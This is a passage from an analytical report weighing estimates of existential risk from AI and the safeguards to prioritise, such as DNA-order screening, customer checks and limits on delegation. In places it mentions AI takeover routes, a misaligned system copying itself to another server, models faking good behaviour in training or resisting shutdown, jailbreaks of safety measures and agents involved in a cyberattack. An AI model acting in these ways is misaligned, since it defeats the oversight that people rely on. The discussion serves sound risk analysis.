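A sceptic also shouldn't use the same objection to lower the probability of both the fourth and fifth premises, because that counts one doubt twice. Anyone judging the fifth premise has already assumed that AI caused more than a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. If AI could do that, its lack of machines was not much of a barrier. Someone who thinks AI without machines could never get that far should lower the probability of the fourth premise instead.

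*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also disputes the method, objecting that a chain of premises may bias readers towards low estimates because it presents catastrophe as requiring several things to go wrong. One could equally ask what has to go right. If safety depended on three independent protections, each with a 95% chance of holding, the chance that at least one would fail is about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). Neither structure is neutral, and Carlsmith himself calls his number "highly-unstable". He also says that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. His 5% excludes those other risks, including misuse, so an objection that reduced it to zero would not reduce them.

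### Figures without a breakdown

Most well-known estimates can't be broken down this way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

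Earlier estimates concern a different outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. None of these five figures is broken down by pathway, so we can't tell from them how much risk would remain if AI never controlled a robot.

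The largest survey has the same problem. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It did not publish the results of the December 2024 round until September 2026. The 1,489 researchers who answered the question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania. A quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

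Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question also covers both extinction and disempowerment from any future AI advances, so someone who answered 10% might have been thinking of killer robots, an engineered virus or gradual disempowerment.

Subtracting one survey answer from another doesn't solve this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which each respondent received one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for harm from AI advances in general, but 10% for harm from people's inability to control AI, even though the second is only part of the first. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently made as much difference as the distinction we want to measure.

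Respondents to the same survey rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion ranked second, followed by dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses and by authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. None of these scenarios requires AI to seize power with machines, though the ratings don't measure how likely respondents thought each one was.

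*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The models' agreement with the researchers is weak evidence, because models learn from human writing, including a great deal about AI risk.

### Surveys that divide the risk

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which scenario was responsible. The choices included a single superintelligence seizing control, war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and Christiano's two scenarios of gradual decline and influence-seeking AI. Respondents rated no scenario as much more likely than the rest, and they thought that something not on the list might well be responsible. If they were right, ruling out one form of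 takeover would leave a large part of the risk. But the survey is old, and it didn't cover which scenarios required robots.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

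| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can't tell from the difference between the rows how much of the risk depends on AI's physical abilities, because cognitive abilities differ between the scenarios too. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A scenario with highly capable software but clumsy robots would best test the physical-reach objection, but the forecasters weren't asked about one. The 2% in the slow scenario also doesn't measure the risk without a takeover, because AI could still become far more capable between 2030 and 2100.

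The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This ranking may not hold for disasters a million times larger, but it shows that forecasters consider causes other than rogue robots.

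*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Michael Noetel and colleagues, divides the risk more finely. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk. They judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

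Those 18 probabilities add up to more than 180%, so they can't be parts of a single total. A single cyberattack on a bank could count under several headings. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Dangerous capabilities could contribute to a takeover, but the other four risks could occur without one.

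Sceptics about extinction may still expect other serious harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters who disagreed sharply. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The longer period explains some of this convergence.

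### What academic papers assume about infrastructure

An estimate of takeover risk should account for where AI would get its chips, electricity and machines. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed such requirements. The papers mostly treated AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities would keep growing.

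The philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI progress will run into limits, such as the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller. This favours the sceptic. Leggett compares uncontrolled AI to a market economy in which companies already manipulate people better than any person could. That comparison supports concern about structural risk, which doesn't require a takeover.

Based on the review, sceptics can fairly complain that if the estimates in these papers were made without considering who would repair the power stations, they don't yet include a discount for the dependence objection. But the omission could also hide risks that would raise an estimate, such as society's growing reliance on a few AI companies. The review leaves out much of the debate, because it covers only papers that two academic databases listed by September 2024. Carlsmith's report, which does discuss factories,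 computing power and human labour, first appeared outside the journals.

Bareis and colleagues also criticise attaching probabilities to such events, because numbers make speculation look precise. The same criticism applies to a sceptic who claims that embodiment reduces the risk by 90%.

### Ten points of risk

The share of risk that rests on autonomous physical takeover depends on the objection, as this invented example can show. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. They assign five of those ten percentage points to AI takeover, three to misuse, and two to structural risk and accidents. Of the five takeover points, two require AI to run machines itself, and three involve AI acting through people and networks.

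Suppose this person accepts the physical-reach objection and discounts the machine takeovers by 90%. The two points become 0.2, and the total falls to 8.2. If they instead accept the drive objection, that AI has no motive to take over by any route, they have reason to discount all five takeover points. The same 90% discount reduces those five points to 0.5 and the total to 5.5.

| Objection accepted | Points discounted by 90% | Risk left |
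|---|---|---|
| Physical reach | 2 (takeover with machines) | 8.2 |
| Drive | 5 (all takeover) | 5.5 |
| Understanding | 8 (all takeover and misuse) | 2.8 |

The understanding objection lowers the estimate the most, because incompetent AI would also be of little use to attackers. But the figure in the last row is probably too low, because the two points for structural risk and accidents could grow if institutions rely on AI that understands too little.

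The dependence objection counts against extinction but not against loss of control, so its effect on the estimate is harder to judge. That effect depends on whether the ten points cover extinction alone or both outcomes.

The calculation treats the pathways as separate, which they are not. An AI that couldn't get control of machines might try to work through people instead. If half of the 1.8 points removed by the physical-reach objection shifted to working through people, the total would be 9.1 instead of 8.2.

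One pathway can also make another more likely. An army that gives AI control of its drones to keep up with a rival supplies machines that a takeover would otherwise lack. An epidemic started by a terrorist could leave a government too weak to stop a rogue system, or so short of workers that it automates in a hurry. Reducing misuse or reckless delegation would therefore also lower some of the takeover risk. In other cases, lowering one risk raises another. For example, making AI more obedient lowers the risk of takeover but makes the AI easier to misuse.

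The size of the discount should also depend on the evidence for each objection. Clumsy robots and human-run factories limit what AI can do today, which supports the physical-reach objection, but that objection removes only 1.8 points in this example. The understanding objection would remove the most, 7.2 points, but AI's results in hacking and persuasion are direct evidence against it.

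## Which safeguards gain priority if the objections are accepted

Accepting the physical-reach objection removed only 1.8 of the ten points in the invented example, so a policymaker who accepts it still has most of the risk to deal with. If she thinks that AI controls no machines that could do large-scale harm, that laboratory work stays difficult, and that people still run the power stations and chip factories, she would expect harm to come mostly through attackers, computer networks and institutions. She would therefore give priority to safeguards that interrupt those pathways.

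### Checks on DNA orders

If physical work is what holds attackers back, it makes sense to check the supplies they need for it. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence usually needs synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and the ability to make something with it. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks are the same whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

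Voluntary screening of DNA orders has worked badly. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants much better screening by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would order from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

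On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for some buyers of synthetic DNA and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory must also refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

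Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Kevin Esvelt, who worked on the 1918 influenza test, also points out that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science). But joining so many pieces takes laboratory skill, so this gap is more useful to a trained biologist than to a novice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

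Bills in both houses of Congress address screening. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into a law that covers all suppliers, whoever their customers are.

American rules can't control the whole market, since about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Britain was considering a screening law in August 2026 but had only issued guidance, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could still spread, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States.

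Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests. The companies had distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

The best available estimate of the overall effect is a forecast from the expert survey. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% with more capable LLMs, and at 0.4% if DNA screening were also compulsory and the models had stronger safeguards. The experts judged the two measures together, so we can't tell how much of the reduction would come from screening.

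### Customer checks and network defence

Developers can also check who gets access to their most powerful models. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. Axios reported that OpenAI said in September it would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A check like this lets a power company's security team use these capabilities while denying them to an attacker.

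There is little direct evidence of how well customer checks work. Attackers can borrow or buy someone else's identity, as the RentAHuman listing for verified accounts suggests. They can also use an open-weight model, which needs no account. These checks are therefore most useful while the best closed models are much more capable than the open ones.

Patching and network defence work whichever model an attacker uses, because they remove the weakness the attack relies on. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who sell digital products in the EU have had to give warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation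 Roundup* (2026). The warning helps defenders react sooner, but organisations still have to install the patch.

### Limits on manipulation and delegation

The EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban is hard to enforce because a manipulative conversation can look much like an honest argument. Labelling AI-written messages doesn't seem to help either.

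More directly, a regulator could limit how fast and how much chatbots write when they campaign for a party or raise money, because speed gave AI its lead in the persuasion experiments. But legitimate users would find slow chatbots irritating, and anyone running a covert campaign would ignore the rule.

Limits on delegation address a different danger, which is that institutions will hand over decisions they can't then check or reverse. Since 2018 people in the EU have had the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A bank therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

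Human approval may still achieve little if staff trust the software too much or no longer know how to do the work. A stricter rule could require them to decide a random sample of cases without AI. This would keep them in practice and show managers how often the software was wrong. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, continuing to ask employers for pay records would probably have prevented many false debts. Nobody has measured how much such rules would reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment.

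### What would lose priority

Safeguards against an AI that takes over robot factories or armed drones would lose the most priority, because the policymaker thinks such a takeover is unlikely. She should still keep any rule that makes it unlikely. Because her view relies on physical limits on what AI can do, she also has a strong reason to support agreements that preserve those limits. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

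Research that is useful only if AI has goals of its own would also lose priority. Examples include designing systems that have no reason to resist being switched off and testing whether a model behaves well during training only to avoid having its goals changed. The loss of priority would be limited, however, because a system with goals of its own could still act through people and networks. The drive objection would be a much stronger reason to cut this research than the physical bottlenecks are.

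### What keeps its value either way

Securing a model's weights prevents outsiders from stealing the model and running a copy without the developer's restrictions. The same controls make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to another server. The benefit may be temporary, since open-weight models can reach similar abilities within months.

Refusal training, which Heylighen recommends despite his doubts about AI takeover, interrupts misuse when someone asks a model for help. It can also stop a model from taking a harmful step that nobody requested. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that testers took about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so these safeguards delay skilled attackers but don't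 reliably stop them.

Refusals offer much less protection when attackers can modify the model. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusal training from the largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for less than $200.

Incident reporting is useful whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned agent or a badly configured test, because other organisations can look for the same problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so a rule that required identifying the culprit first would have delayed the warning. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

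Outside audits can reveal that another safeguard has failed, although they do not stop attacks. They also reduce reliance on companies that have a financial interest in finding their own models safe. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes DeepMind's stricter security standard but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

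### What developers and regulators already cover

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the AI Act. Developers who follow its safety chapter must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two leading companies track similar risks.

| | Harm through people or networks | AI acting or improving on its own |
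|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation | AI research ability and misalignment |

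Eight of the eleven entries concern harm through people or networks, and the other three don't require robots either. A policymaker who accepted the physical-reach objection could therefore keep almost the whole list. But the categories don't show how much money or staff time each risk gets, so spending might still not match her priorities.

The main disagreement in the table is about persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework rated a model "critical" if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI argued did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead handles persuasion through measures such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

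Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society also has to respond to AI persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking an ability as dangerous as the one described in the first version of its framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, though in March 2026 it still called the new threshold "exploratory" (Google DeepMind, 2026).

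Later evidence partly supports both companies, since AI out-persuaded champion debaters but most of the effect faded within months. Someone who takes the physical-reach objection seriously has a particular reason to side with Google DeepMind, because an AI that controls no machines would have to get people to act for it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, is also voluntary. It covers AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in earlier versions to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported. A policymaker who wants dependable safeguards against misuse therefore has a reason to put them into law.

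None of the three company frameworks has a main category for institutions that gradually delegate too much to AI. The EU Code comes closer because it requires developers to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. But a developer can't easily see how a tax office uses its model, so limits on delegation probably have to come from governments and the institutions themselves.

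### Whether to move the money

The case for shifting priorities is that money should go to the risks that remain if the objections are right. Attackers have already used AI to break into real organisations. Safeguards against misuse are also easier to test than research meant to prevent an AI takeover, because nobody can count the takeovers a project prevented. An inspector can test DNA screening by ordering disguised fragments and counting how many suppliers send them. Many of these safeguards would be worthwhile even if AI added nothing to the danger. Gronvall, for example, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

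One argument against a large shift is that people may choose to remove the bottlenecks. For example, laboratories used to order most of their synthetic DNA from companies that could check each request, but many can now make it themselves with benchtop DNA printers. Companies could similarly automate more laboratories, and armies could give AI control of more drones. Research on AI behaviour may take years to produce results, so a government that waited until the bottlenecks were gone might start too late.

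Another argument is that work on AI conduct also reduces misuse. For example, a model that was better at recognising deception would have been less useful to the attackers who misled Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment. Monitoring could detect an agent breaking into another company's network whether or not a criminal had ordered the break-in.

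However, some alignment research may increase misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, so the policymaker would need to look at individual projects before cutting or protecting the whole field.

### How confidence changes the ranking

In the invented example, AI takeover accounted for five percentage points of risk and misuse for three. Suppose the policymaker can fund one of two projects that cost the same. Research on AI with goals of its own would remove 20% of the takeover risk, which is 1 point (0.2 × 5). Checks on customers who use powerful models would remove 30% of the misuse risk, which is 0.9 points (0.3 × 3).

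The value of the research depends on her confidence in the physical-reach objection. If the objection is right, the takeover risk falls by 1.8 points, from 5 to 3.2. If c is the probability she gives to its being right, the research is worth:

0.2 × (5 − 1.8c)

| Confidence in the objection | Value of the research (points) | Value of customer checks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
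| 50% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The ranking changes when she is about 28% confident in the objection. Even if she were certain of it, the research would still be worth 0.64 points, so she would have a reason to fund it next rather than abandon it.

The result depends heavily on whether the research also affects misuse. If it removed 5% of the misuse risk, it would gain 0.15 points, and the checks would come first only if her confidence in the objection reached about 69%. If it removed 10%, the research would come first however confident she was. If it made models more obedient and increased misuse by 5%, the checks would come first even if she thought the objection was completely wrong. With these numbers, she would learn more from finding out how each research project affects misuse than from working out exactly how much lacking a body limits AI.
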